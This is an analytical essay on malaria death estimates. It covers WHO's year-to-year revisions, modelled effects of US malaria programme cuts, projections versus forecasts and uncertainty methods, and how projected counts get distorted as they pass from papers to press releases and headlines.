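In the countries with the most malaria, WHO bases its estimate of malaria deaths on total child deaths rather than multiplying cases by a death rate. It estimates the share of deaths among children under five that malaria causes, applies that share to the total number of deaths in that age group, and adds an estimate for everyone aged five and over. The result depends heavily on the malaria share, which is hard to measure because children with fever may die at home of malaria, pneumonia or sepsis.

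In 2021 WHO adopted a new statistical method for estimating causes of death in young children, which raised the share attributed to malaria from 4.8% to 7.8%, an increase of more than 60%. If children accounted for about 70% of malaria deaths before the change, an increase of that size in their deaths would raise WHO's original estimate for 2019 from 409,000 to about 590,000. The revised estimate was 558,000, so the higher share explains the size of the revision reasonably well.

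Target Malaria's *World Malaria Report 2021* compares the 627,000 deaths in 2020 with the 409,000 in 2019 and calls the difference a significant increase, though it adds that part of it came from a new method of estimating deaths. The new method accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. It added 149,000 deaths to the 2019 estimate, and deaths then rose by 69,000 in 2020.

WHO updates its models and data every year and applies them to past years, so figures are consistent within a report but not comparable between reports. The latest revision is smaller than the one in 2021 and easier to overlook. In its 2025 report, WHO estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths for 2024. A year later, it estimated 287 million cases and 634,000 deaths for 2025. *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says* (Santhosh, 2026) reports these as increases of 9 million cases and about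 6,000 deaths over 2024, so WHO must have revised its 2024 figures.

| | 2024, as published in 2025 | 2024, as revised in 2026 | 2025 | Real change | Apparent change between reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 282 million | about 278 million | 287 million | +9 million | +5 million |
| Deaths | 610,000 | about 628,000 | 634,000 | +6,000 | +24,000 |

WHO's revision added about 18,000 deaths to its 2024 estimate, three times the estimated increase from 2024 to 2025. Comparing the headline figures in the two reports would therefore make the rise in deaths look four times as large as WHO estimates. The same comparison would understate the rise in cases, because WHO revised the 2024 case figure downwards. Revisions to cases and deaths can go in opposite directions because WHO estimates the two separately in many countries.

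Even the consistent figure of 6,000 is about 1% of the total, and the total is uncertain by much more than that. In the baseline for the COVID-19 scenarios, the 95% interval for Africa ran from 308,000 to 498,000 deaths. A change between years, like a difference between scenarios, can be known more precisely than the total, because some errors affect both estimates equally. But a 1% rise is too small to show with much confidence that deaths increased, let alone why.

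### The US programme in 2025

The President's Malaria Initiative (PMI), a US government programme that began in 2005, pays for nets, insecticide spraying, preventive drugs and treatment, mostly in Africa. Its future became uncertain in early 2025, when the US government ordered a review of foreign aid and ended many grants. In *Estimating the potential malaria morbidity and mortality avertable* (*Lancet*, 2025), Symons, Lubinda and colleagues estimated how much malaria the programme would prevent in 2025 if it worked as planned.

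Researchers simulated malaria in Africa in 2025 with the nets, drugs and spraying that PMI had planned to supply, and again without them. The Malaria Atlas Project's summary page for the study reports 13.6 million more cases and 104,000 more deaths without these supplies. An earlier preprint had estimated 107,000 more deaths, with a 95% interval from 71,000 to 166,000, so the two estimates differ by far less than the uncertainty. Both figures would be higher if the latest estimate included PMI's supplies for diagnosis, severe malaria and preventive treatment in pregnancy.

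PMI prevents about one death for every 130 cases it prevents, while malaria worldwide kills about one person per 450 cases. Much of PMI's money goes to medicines, which save people who would have fallen ill with or without the programme, so the difference does not mean that the prevented cases would have been unusually severe.

The projected 104,000 additional deaths and the rise of about 6,000 that WHO reported for 2025 measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the projection was wrong. The 104,000 is the difference between two simulated versions of 2025, while the 6,000 is the actual change from 2024 to 2025. PMI was active in 2024, and it did not disappear completely in 2025.

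The comparison for 2025 lacks a figure for how much PMI delivered that year. Nikitin, Winskill and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the impact of PMI’s malaria control activities, 2005-2024*, took the programme's share of each country's supplies from planning documents that PMI used to publish. Those documents became inaccessible after the 2025 order on foreign aid. Even for 2024, Nikitin and colleagues had to assume the same shares as in 2023, the last year for which they could estimate them with confidence.

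Spending is a rough substitute. The United States contributed $1.2 billion to malaria control in 2025, down 17% from $1.45 billion in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Malaria deaths climb to 634,000 as funding falls short* (2026). PMI spent only $656 million in 2024, so the $1.45 billion evidently includes US money that reached malaria programmes by other routes. If the whole $250 million reduction had come out of PMI, the programme would have lost 38% of its budget.

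The table shows what WHO's total for 2025 would have been with PMI at full strength, assuming that the additional deaths are proportional to the share of the programme that was lost.

| Share of PMI lost in 2025 | Additional deaths | Total for 2025 with a full programme | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 634,000 | +6,000 |
| 17% | 18,000 | 616,000 | −12,000 |
| 38% | 40,000 | 594,000 | −34,000 |
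| All | 104,000 | 530,000 | −98,000 |

Every row is consistent with WHO's 634,000. The last row requires that deaths would have fallen by 16% in a single year without the cut, which is hard to believe after a decade of little progress. WHO's figure would therefore be evidence against the estimate of 104,000 if PMI had stopped completely on 1 January, but with a partial cut it would neither support nor rule out the estimate.

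Deaths may not follow spending so closely. Nets from earlier years continue to protect people after the money stops, which would delay some of the harm. But a sudden halt to shipments could leave clinics without drugs even if the money returned later in the year. Other funders also changed their contributions. *Malaria Progress Stalls As Mosquitoes Evolve And Funding Falls* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that total malaria funding fell 10.8%, from $3.98 billion to $3.55 billion, so US cuts account for a little over half of the reduction.

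The retrospective study by Nikitin and colleagues offers some support for the size of the *Lancet* estimate. They used two models, from the Malaria Atlas Project and Imperial College London, and estimated that PMI prevented 1.1 million deaths between 2005 and 2024 (95% interval 0.7 to 1.5 million). In 2024 the death rate in 25 partner countries was 15.7% lower than it would have been without the programme. If these countries had about 500,000 malaria deaths that year, a round figure somewhat below the total for all of Africa, the programme prevented about 93,000 deaths in 2024.

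The *Lancet* study's equivalent percentage is 37.5%, higher than 15.7% mostly because its denominator is smaller. The study covers only the areas where PMI concentrates its work, and 104,000 is 37.5% of about 277,000 deaths, well under half of the African total.

The agreement between the two models is less impressive than Nikitin and colleagues suggest by calling them independent. The Imperial model reproduces the infection levels on the Malaria Atlas Project's maps, and both models rely on the same estimates of what PMI supplied. They differ in how they divide credit between funders. Suppose a district would have 400 cases with no nets, 280 if 30% of people slept under one and 220 if 60% did, and that PMI pays for half of the nets. The Malaria Atlas Project's method gives PMI half the credit for the whole reduction of 180, which is 90 cases. The Imperial method removes only PMI's nets,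 so cases rise from 220 to 280 and PMI gets credit for 60. Only the Imperial method estimates what would happen if the programme stopped and nobody replaced it.

A better test of the 2025 estimate would check whether malaria rose most in the countries that lost the most US supplies, preferably using countries where WHO relies on clinic reports. PMI supplied a large share of the nets or drugs in some countries and very little in others, and Howerton and Lessler's methods need this kind of variation. According to Cullinan, cases in 2025 increased most in Ethiopia and Nigeria and dropped significantly in Madagascar and Malawi. All four are PMI partner countries, and Ethiopia and Madagascar are among the ten whose estimates are based on clinic reports. US funding cuts alone do not explain this pattern, unless Ethiopia lost much more of its supplies than Madagascar did.

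The data for such a comparison may also get worse. Arnaud Le Menach, who leads WHO's work on malaria data, told Reuters that reduced funding can weaken surveillance. If clinics run out of tests, they confirm fewer cases, so a country that lost a lot of support could appear to have less malaria.

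## Does weak evidence about parameters rule out a forecast?

WHO's scenarios for 2020 and the estimate for 2025 without US supplies described conditions that nobody had called likely, which is reason enough not to read them as forecasts. Walker and colleagues gave a different reason for their disclaimer about Cambodia, namely that some parameter values came from expert elicitation or limited evidence. Written out in full, the argument is:

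1. Some important parameters rest on expert judgement or on few data.
2. The projected cases and deaths are sensitive to those parameters.
3. The published spread of results leaves out the uncertainty about them.
4. A forecast has to include that uncertainty.
5. Therefore the results are not a forecast.

All four premises are true of the Cambodian model. For example, the 50 runs of each policy differ only by chance. *Levels of Error in Population Forecasts* (Hoem, 1972) separated pure randomness from errors in birth and death rates and in their trends. The spread of the 50 runs covers only the randomness.

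However, the conclusion already follows from the narrow spread and the definition of a forecast. The weak evidence and the sensitivity of the results to the parameters explain why leaving out parameter uncertainty matters. If Walker and colleagues had known every influential parameter to within 1%, the omission would have done little harm.

The argument therefore shows only that these results are not a forecast, because the modellers did not do the analysis a forecast requires. To show that nobody could make a forecast from the same evidence, the argument would also need the premise that nobody can defend a probability distribution for the parameters with weak evidence.

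### Putting expert judgement through a model

Bayesian statisticians are willing to state a probability distribution for a parameter even when the evidence about it is poor, because they treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces this idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926. The share of untreated severe malaria cases that end in death is a fixed number, but a specialist who doesn't know it can still judge that it probably lies between 30% and 80%. On this view, poor evidence makes the distribution wider.

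A modeller can then put the distribution through the model. If k stands for a full set of parameter values and s for a policy, the probability of each number of deaths Y is

P(Y | s) = Σₖ P(k) × P(Y | k, s).

In practice, modellers calculate this with a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, and the resulting distribution of deaths for each policy can be very wide.

Forecasts are also possible when a decision has yet to be made, as an example from Raftery's own university shows. Each December, the statistics department at the University of Washington decides how many students to offer funded places for the following September. If too few accept, students from other departments fill the teaching posts, and if too many accept, the department has to look for extra money. Raftery asked each faculty member for a probability distribution of the research posts they expected to have, and combined the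 answers with past records of acceptances and dropouts. He then calculated a distribution of unfilled posts for each possible number of offers. With 20 offers the department was as likely to lose posts as to need money, and with 23 it had one chance in three of losing posts. The chair chose 23, and the department could fund everyone who accepted.

This single success is weak evidence for the method, but it shows that a health ministry could ask for a separate forecast for each policy it might choose.

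In 2003 UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, published "plausibility bounds" around its estimates for whole countries. The bounds were based partly on expert opinion, and specialists warned readers not to treat them as formal confidence intervals. Alkema, Raftery and Clark (2007), in *Probabilistic Projections of HIV Prevalence Using Bayesian Melding*, proposed replacing the bounds with probabilities.

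The UNAIDS model has four adjustable parameters: the infection rate, the share of people at risk at the start, the year the epidemic began, and how behaviour changes as people see others die. Alkema and colleagues gave them very vague starting distributions. For example, the infection rate could be anything from 0 to 15, and the share at risk anything from 0 to 100%. For towns and cities in Uganda they then

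- drew 200,000 combinations of the four values and ran the model with each;
- gave each run a weight according to how well it matched HIV tests at five antenatal clinics, and a weight of zero if it put prevalence in 1980 above 10%, which experts considered impossible;
- drew 3,000 runs in proportion to those weights and read the forecast from them.

They also repeated the procedure with the later data removed, to see what the method would have forecast earlier.

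| Clinic data used | Median forecast of HIV prevalence in 2010 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1994 | 1% | 0–23% |
| Up to 1998 | 1% | 0–7% |
| Up to 2002 | 4% | 2–7% |

A forecast of 0–23% reflects how weak the evidence is, but it is not very useful. The clinic results from 1995 to 2002 fell well inside the intervals calculated from the earlier data.

Even with data up to 2002, the infection rate remained very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 12.7. The forecast was much more precise because a fast epidemic that began late produces nearly the same clinic results as a slow one that began early. The data determine the combination of infection rate and starting date fairly well, but neither separately. Judging a forecast by its worst-known parameter is therefore a mistake unless one also checks whether data on the outcome constrain the forecast. In Griffin and colleagues' malaria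 model, verbal autopsies determined the number of deaths in the same way, whatever the experts thought about severe malaria outside hospital.

The Cambodian model would be harder to treat this way because it has far more than four parameters, and 200,000 runs at three minutes each would take one processor over a year. Walker and colleagues suggest statistical methods designed to fit such models with fewer runs. The model's size is probably not a decisive obstacle, because a more efficient version of the UNAIDS sampling method has worked for an HIV model with about 30 parameters.

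### Overconfident experts and missing mechanisms

Experts' probability distributions are useful only if their probabilities are about right. O'Hagan reports that in studies where people gave 95% intervals, perhaps as few as 65% of the intervals contained the true value. For a bell-shaped distribution, this means the real standard deviation is about 2.1 times the one the experts implied. Suppose a panel's 95% interval for the chance that a failed malaria treatment leads to severe illness is 1% to 4%, with a best estimate of 2%. If the panel is that overconfident, the interval should run from about 0.5% to 8.6%. Projected deaths are nearly proportional to this chance, so their interval would widen by about as much.

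O'Hagan thinks the 65% may partly reflect the questions, because researchers tend to pick facts with surprising answers. But he also distrusts 95% intervals and prefers to ask for medians and quartiles, because of answers he got from people on his courses. He asked them how long a taxi journey to Heathrow Airport might take. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a time they were 95% sure not to exceed or one they were "almost sure" not to exceed.

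He also raises a more basic problem with panels, which is whose beliefs the combined distribution represents. An average of several experts' distributions may match nobody's beliefs. In his method, the panel agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe. In 2014 he used it with five experts to obtain a distribution for the number of long-term illnesses among people aged 85 and over in the UK in 2035. Nobody can check that distribution for another nine years, so users have to judge it by how carefully the panel worked.

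These are reasons to widen experts' distributions and to test experts on questions with known answers, but they do not show that a distribution is impossible. The model's structure is a harder problem. An example came from Uganda soon after the apparently successful test of the UNAIDS method, when HIV prevalence rose in 2006 after a long decline. Bao and Raftery (2010), in *A stochastic infection rate model for estimating and projecting national HIV prevalence*, found that the UNAIDS intervals had clearly missed this rise, although the five-year projections had worked well for most countries. Because the model kept the infection rate constant, hardly any choice of parameters could make prevalence rise again after a sustained fall, so drawing more values or using wider distributions would not have helped.

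Bao and Raftery let the infection rate r change at random from year to year:

log r(t) = log r(t−1) + a random step with standard deviation σ.

They expected σ to be about 0.07. The rate would then probably be within a factor of 1.4 of its starting value after five years and within a factor of 1.6 after ten, so forecasts further ahead are less certain. When they removed the last five years of data, the new intervals included the rise that occurred in Uganda and a decline in Kenya that the old model had ruled out. For Gabon, where there were very few data, both models missed a fall in prevalence.

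A missing mechanism can make a forecast wrong even when modellers know every parameter exactly, so it doesn't show that weak evidence about parameters rules out a forecast. Walker and colleagues are right that their Cambodian results are not a forecast, but mainly because they ran each policy with one set of parameter values, which left the published spread narrow.

### Ranking policies when the counts are uncertain

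Modellers who warn against taking their projected death counts literally usually still want readers to trust their ranking of policies. One could object that if the evidence for a parameter is too weak to project deaths, it is also too weak to rank policies. Whether this is right depends on how the parameter affects the comparison.

Suppose a country's current malaria drug will fail in 50,000 patients next year and a new drug would fail in 30,000. A fifth of the patients who become severely ill will die, but the chance that a failed treatment leads to severe illness could be from 0.5% to 5%. For the cost of switching drugs, the country could instead buy bed nets that good trials show would prevent 40 deaths.

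| Chance of severe illness after failure | Deaths with current drug | Deaths with new drug | Deaths the new drug prevents | Deaths the nets prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 40 |

The new drug results in 40% fewer deaths than the current one in every row. The chance of severe illness multiplies deaths under both drugs, so an error in it cancels out of the ratio. The ranges of 50 to 500 deaths under the current drug and 30 to 300 under the new one overlap only because they combine different rows. The true chance of severe illness is the same whichever drug the country buys, so the evidence can separate the drugs despite the overlap.

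A modeller can make the same mistake in a simulation by drawing the chance of severe illness separately for each drug. If 0.5% to 5% is a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale, the new drug will then look worse in about 27% of comparisons. Runge and colleagues recommend pairing, which means comparing runs that have the same parameter values and differ only in the scenario.

The choice between the new drug and the nets is much less secure. The chance of severe illness affects the benefit of the drug but not that of the nets, so an error in estimating it does not cancel out. The drug is the better purchase only if the chance is above 1%. Lubell and colleagues' model of rapid malaria tests had the same weakness, since replacing the panel's median answer with its highest one reversed the advice for high-transmission areas.

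Errors can also fail to cancel when a policy acts on transmission. If each infection leads to 1.3 others, a policy that cuts transmission by 30% lowers that number to 0.91, and malaria gradually dies out. If each infection leads to 2 others, the same policy lowers it to 1.4, and malaria persists. A mistake in the biting rate could therefore change whether the model projects elimination, even though every scenario contains the same mistake.

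In the Cambodian model, some policy comparisons are more robust than others. Giving radical cure to more vivax patients prevented more deaths than it caused at every death rate in the published range for untreated vivax. The case for "unified" treatment, which also gives radical cure to people who test positive only for falciparum, depends on more assumptions. For example, Walker and colleagues assumed that tests miss vivax in half of mixed infections. If h is the share missed, unified treatment raises the share of detected mixed infections that get radical cure from 0.82 × (1 − h) to 0.82. The gain is 41 percentage points at h = 0.5, but it would be zero if tests never missed vivax.

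Patients who have only falciparum run the risk of taking primaquine without any benefit to themselves from clearing hypnozoites. By the rough calculation for vivax patients given earlier, radical cure prevents about 21 deaths per million and causes about 5. If only a share v of the patients who test positive for falciparum also carry dormant vivax parasites, the net number of deaths prevented per million is about

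21v − 5,

which is positive only if v is above 24%. With a death rate of 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the threshold falls to 16%. Counting the infections that treated patients no longer pass on would lower it further, so unified treatment may well be the better policy even where v is small. But its advantage does not follow from the cancelling of shared errors. The modellers' sensitivity analysis measured how each parameter changed the totals, which leaves open whether any of them would change the order of the policies.

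Even a reliable ranking may not be enough for a decision. The new drug in the example might prevent 20 deaths or 200, and a ministry that has to pay extra for it needs to know which number is closer to the truth.

### Projections that people use as forecasts

A less charitable explanation of the disclaimer is that it protects modellers from being proved wrong. If a projection only shows what would follow from its assumptions, later death counts cannot refute it unless those assumptions came true. Demographers have argued about this for decades.

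Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, describes how the distinction between projections and forecasts arose. The pioneering American demographer P. K. Whelpton simply called his figures for future population "estimates". When birth rates unexpectedly rose in the mid-1940s, the official agencies that had published such figures were deeply embarrassed. Demand was too strong for them to stop publishing, but they did not want the public to think that their censuses were equally unreliable. Someone then proposed calling the figures projections, meaning that they only worked out the consequences of stated assumptions. Keyfitz writes that "the fiction served a valuable purpose". It protected the agencies from blame while users went on treating the numbers as forecasts.

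Users of projections are supposed to study the assumptions and choose the set they find most convincing. Whelpton once published 27 projections, combining three levels each of births, deaths and migration, and Keyfitz doubts that anyone can keep them all in mind. A hurried user may look only at the results and pick the number that seems right. Keyfitz remarks that anyone who chooses a projection because they like its result might as well choose among random numbers.

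Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in the introduction to a book on population forecasting, go further and call the distinction between projections and forecasts false. A projection is correct by definition unless it contains an arithmetical mistake. Yet demographers publish only a few of the countless projections they could calculate, and Ahlburg and Lutz infer that they choose the central one because they consider it the most likely. They make a similar point about "high" and "low" variants, which users take for confidence intervals despite warnings and which would otherwise have little apparent purpose. They therefore prefer the word "forecast" wherever demographers have any predictive intent, even an implicit one.

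On policies, malaria modellers can fairly reply that publishing a scenario does not always imply a prediction. Likelihood was not WHO's reason for publishing a scenario with 75% less treatment, and Walker and colleagues chose their six combinations because a health ministry might consider them. These conditional results can also be tested later, if someone reruns the model under the conditions that occurred.

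The reply does not work for the parameters, because a ministry can choose how many patients receive radical cure but not how likely an infected mosquito is to infect the person it bites. Walker and colleagues set that chance at 50% in all six combinations, and presumably thought 50% more plausible than 5%. To that extent they implicitly intend their results as predictions, in the sense Ahlburg and Lutz describe, and it is reasonable to ask how confident Walker and colleagues are in the values. Readers can infer from the word "indicative" that they should be cautious, but not how cautious.

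Modellers may also answer that a false forecast would do more harm than a disclaimer. This is a fair reason not to publish one number with a narrow band, but a much weaker reason not to publish a wide distribution. Like modellers, decision-makers have an interest in avoiding blame. Raftery points out that they may want to pass responsibility to the forecaster, which is easier when the forecast is a single number.

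Since those debates, official demography has moved towards stating probabilities. Keyfitz noted that by 1982 the United Nations (UN) described its medium projection as the more likely one, while the US Census Bureau still described only assumptions. The UN's high and low projections, which assume half a child more or less per woman than the medium one, still had no probabilities. In July 2014, the UN published probabilistic projections for every country, based on statistical models of past birth and death rates. One reason to use such models is that experts have a poor record of forecasting from scratch. According to Raftery, leading demographers had predicted for 70 years that life expectancy would soon reach a limit, but it kept rising. Experts are better at reviewing the evidence that goes into a forecast, which is closer to what a malaria panel does when it estimates a parameter.

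### Collecting the data that matter most

To turn the Cambodian scenarios into a forecast, modellers would have to fit the model to records from a particular place, because the biting rate and several other influential parameters vary between places. They would need probability distributions for the parameters that those records cannot determine, and more than one version of the uncertain mechanisms. They would also have to run the model under the policies the country has adopted, or weight several possible policies by their probability. They would then issue the forecast before the outcome and compare the two afterwards. A shorter horizon would help, and UNAIDS usually projects HIV no more than five years ahead, half the length of the Cambodian simulation.

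Better data would narrow the resulting forecast, but collecting them costs money. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much a decision would improve if a study removed some of the uncertainty. Let B(d, q) be the benefit of decision d when the uncertain parameter has the value q. The value of learning q exactly is

average over q of [the largest B(d, q)] − the largest of [average over q of B(d, q)].

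The first term is the average benefit for someone who learns q before choosing, and the second is the benefit for someone who has to choose now.

Weak evidence can be enough to choose between the new drug and the nets. Lubell and colleagues derived a distribution for the chance of severe illness after a failed treatment from three severe cases among 159 patients. With that distribution, which averages 1.9%, the drug prevents about 75 deaths on average, against 40 for the nets, so a country that has to decide now should buy the drug. There is a 21% chance that the true value is below 1%, in which case the nets would have been better. Even so, learning the exact value would save only about 3 more lives on average, because the drug is usually the right choice and the loss is small when it isn't. If the nets prevented 75 deaths instead of 40, the same knowledge would save about 16 lives.

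The value of a study depends on how close the options are as well as how uncertain the parameter is. If the two drugs cost the same, a better estimate of the chance of severe illness would not help anyone choose between them, because the new drug is better whatever that chance is. A clinic that has to stock medicine for severe malaria would still want the estimate. The most useful data for a forecast may therefore differ from the most useful data for a policy decision.

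Runge and colleagues recommend running each policy under several values of an uncertain factor to check whether the best policy changes. They consider this the most important way to design a set of scenarios from a decision-maker's point of view. The Menzies School of Health Research plans value-of-information analyses of this kind in its project continuing the Cambodian work.

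## Reporting projected cases and deaths

Even when modellers label a result carefully, it can reach the public as a forecast, because press officers, officials and journalists have to fit a conditional statement into a sentence or a headline. News outlets reported the projections for climate change, for 2020 and for 2025, and the wording changed at almost every step between the modellers and the public.

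### From "could lead to" to "to trigger"

Symons and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their *Nature* paper that climate change "could lead to" 532,000 additional malaria deaths in Africa between 2024 and 2050 "under current control levels" (range 195,000 to 912,000). The Malaria Atlas Project announced the paper with a headline that omits the word "additional". A reader who took the headline literally could conclude that malaria will kill fewer people by 2050 than it killed in 2025 alone.

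The table shows the claim at each stage from the abstract to the press. The last row is *Climate change to trigger half a million more malaria deaths in Africa* (2026), from The Guardian, a Tanzanian newspaper.

| Text | Verb | Marked as extra deaths? | Range | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract by Symons and colleagues | "could lead to" | Yes | Yes | Control at current level, middle emissions path |
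| Press release, headline | "could cause" | No | No | None |
| Press release, text | "could trigger" | Yes | No | Middle emissions path, damage "unmitigated" |
| Tandon, headline | "could lead to" | Yes | No | None |
| The Guardian, headline | "to trigger" | Yes | No | None |

The Guardian's reporter wrote "potentially causing" in the opening sentence, so the certainty came from the headline. A worse mistake appears later in the article, a "93 percent increase in deaths" linked to damaged homes and clinics. In the study, extreme weather accounts for 93% of the additional deaths. At 2024 levels, Africa would have about 15 million malaria deaths over the period, so a 93% increase would mean about 14 million more, roughly 26 times the study's figure.

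### "Deaths could exceed 700,000"

WHO's April 2020 press release, reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *WHO urges countries to move quickly to save lives from malaria*, was fairly careful. It begins with the condition (severe disruption to net campaigns and treatment), then says this "could lead to a doubling", and names 2018 as the year of comparison.

Health Policy Watch's *Combined Impact Of COVID-19 And Malaria Could Be ‘Catastrophic’* (2020) reported that the study "forecast malaria deaths could double". "Forecast" is the wrong word, but the same sentence states the condition for the doubling, and the article later mentions all nine scenarios. Its readers were better informed than those who saw only a quotation from Matshidiso Moeti, then WHO's regional director for Africa, in Healio's *WHO estimates malaria deaths could double because of interruptions caused by COVID-19* (2020). Moeti said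 the modelling "shows deaths could exceed 700,000 this year alone". Deaths exceed 700,000 in only two of the nine scenarios, and both assume that three-quarters of malaria treatment is lost.

The original report can also attach a count to the wrong scenario. In its summary of results, WHO wrote that deaths in the 15 countries with no net campaign planned would rise by 82%, to 112,000, if they lost three-quarters of their treatment but kept their nets. WHO's table gives 110,000 deaths for that scenario, a rise of 78%. The 112,000 figure is for the scenario in which routine net supplies also fall by three-quarters. The error is small, but such mistakes are easy to make with nine scenarios.

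### The USAID memo of 2025

In early 2025 Nicholas Enrich was acting head of global health at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which led the malaria programme PMI. He warned in a draft memo to the agency's leaders, *Risks to U.S. National Security and Public Health* (Enrich, 2025), that permanently halting USAID's programmes would lead to 71,000–166,000 additional malaria deaths "annually".

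That range is the same as the 95% interval in the preprint of the *Lancet* study on PMI. Enrich's table of sources cites a Malaria Atlas Project analysis dated 27 February 2025, and the Malaria Atlas Project confirms that he quoted its estimates. He probably worked from an earlier version of the analysis rather than the preprint, because two other numbers differ slightly. The memo has an upper limit of 17.9 million additional cases and a 39.1% increase in deaths, while the preprint has 17.8 million and 39.0%.

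The memo omitted the central estimate of 107,000 deaths and gave only the range. It presented a simulation of 2025 as an annual toll, although later years could be worse as old nets wear out, or better if other donors step in. It also listed the 39% under "Global", although that figure covered only the parts of 27 African countries where PMI concentrates its work. The 107,000 figure is about 18% of the roughly 600,000 malaria deaths worldwide.

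The numbers then spread through the press. Axios' *USAID official warns of toll Trump's foreign aid cuts will have* (2025) drew on the memo, as did the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald's *18 million additional cases of malaria per year* (2025) and a New York Times report preserved in Harvard Kennedy School's *U.S.A.I.D Memos Detail Human Costs of Cuts to Foreign Aid* (2025). The campaign group Malaria No More cited "new modeling" directly. Enrich repeated his figures to senators in April in *Statement of Nicholas Z. Enrich* (2025).

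| Text | Additional cases | Additional deaths | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 14.9 million (12.5–17.8 million) | 107,000 (71,000–166,000) | – |
| Memo | 12.5–17.9 million | 71,000–166,000 | No central estimate, "annually" |
| Axios | 12.5–17.9 million | Up to 166,000 | No lower limit for deaths |
| New York Times | Up to 18 million | As many as 166,000 | No lower limits, credited to USAID |
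| Deccan Herald, headline | 18 million | – | Upper limit presented as the estimate |
| Malaria No More | Nearly 15 million | 107,000 | "Disruptions" in place of a complete stop |
| Senate statement | 39% increase | Up to 166,000 | Percentage for deaths applied to cases |

The last row overstates the effect on cases about threefold, since the preprint's figure for cases was 12.6%. The Express Tribune's *Trump's aid block could cause deaths, says USAID official* apparently applies the misreported percentage to tuberculosis, giving an "almost 40% increase" where Enrich had written 28–32%.

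The New York Times also reported a worst case as a yearly expectation, unless its reporters had a different draft. Enrich's draft describes 28,000 cases of diseases such as Ebola as a "worst case scenario", based on the West African epidemic of 2014–2016. The newspaper's list gave more than 28,000 new cases every year.

Repetition can also make one estimate look like two. Genetic Literacy Project's *How the U.S. aid freeze threatens the global fight against malaria* reprints a 2025 fact sheet by the health policy organisation KFF, which lists the memo's range and "a recent modeling study" as separate findings. Both sets of numbers came from the Malaria Atlas Project, but a reader would naturally assume that USAID and a group of academics had reached almost the same numbers independently.

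### How people respond to ranges and hedges

Officials may leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce public trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants saw a number alone, and others saw it with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

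These findings give some support for reporting a range such as "71,000 to 166,000". But the experiments dealt with facts on topics such as migration and global warming, where the uncertain quantity already has a true value. They do not show how people would respond to a range for deaths in a scenario that might never happen.

Readers can also misinterpret words for probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities they took the panel's phrases to mean. The panel defines "very likely" as a chance above 90%, but readers gave phrases like this less extreme values, even with the definitions in front of them. Putting numbers beside the words in the sentence helped. "Could" is vaguer because it has no official definition and fits a 2% chance as well as a 60%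 chance.

Ranges reported without a central value are open to biased interpretation. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in *Seeing What You Want to See* that people's motivations and worldviews influenced which values within a range they thought most likely. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A supporter of foreign aid can settle on 166,000 from Enrich's range, and an opponent on 71,000, although the model's best estimate was 107,000.

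None of these studies tests whether readers confuse a scenario with a forecast. An inexpensive experiment could test this directly. One group would read that deaths could exceed 700,000 this year, and another that deaths would exceed 700,000 if three-quarters of treatment stopped. Both groups would then say how likely they thought it was that deaths would exceed 700,000. If the second group's answers were no lower, stating the condition would be helping readers less than modellers assume.

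### What reporting guidelines ask for

Several guidelines cover parts of the problem. GATHER, an 18-item checklist published by Stevens, Alkema and colleagues (2016) in *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting*, is meant for estimates such as WHO's yearly death counts. Under it, researchers should list their data sources, report a quantitative measure of uncertainty, discuss the assumptions that affect interpretation, and explain why an updated estimate differs from the previous one. That explanation would help readers compare death counts from two WHO reports.

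Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) set out EPIFORGE, a list of 19 reporting items for forecasts, in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. They ask researchers to state whether they made the forecast before or after the outcome, describe how they tested its accuracy, and explain the results and their uncertainty in non-technical terms. A scenario study falls partly outside this framework because researchers can score its accuracy only after establishing which conditions occurred.

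The principles of the Neglected Tropical Diseases Modelling Consortium, a network of groups that model diseases such as river blindness, are closer to the malaria case. In *Modelling for policy*, Behrend, Basáñez and colleagues (2020) recommend involving users of the results throughout the work, documenting the model and data completely, communicating uncertainty, and producing testable outcomes.

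All three concern what researchers publish. A journalist working from a press release will rarely open the checklist, and a paper that satisfied every item could still have led to the Guardian's headline. The press release and the abstract therefore need their own rules.

### Rules for a projected count

**A projection's condition is less likely to be cut if it comes before the count**, because quotations and headlines often end after the number. It also has to be the right condition. Malaria Atlas Project's *MAP Study Highlights Impact of Threatened Malaria Funding Cuts* (2025) announced that the US President's Malaria Initiative (PMI) could prevent more than 13 million cases that year if it ran at full strength. The Financial Times attributed those cases to "proposed US cuts" in the headline of *More than 13mn people in Africa could catch malaria* (2025), but the proposal was to cut the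 budget by nearly half. The 13.6 million cases are the difference between a full programme and none. In proportion, a 47% cut would lead to about 6.4 million cases, and possibly fewer, because losing the first nets does less harm than losing the last. When an earlier US government proposed a 44% cut, Winskill, Slater and colleagues (2017) modelled that cut specifically in *The US President's Malaria Initiative, Plasmodium falciparum transmission and mortality*.

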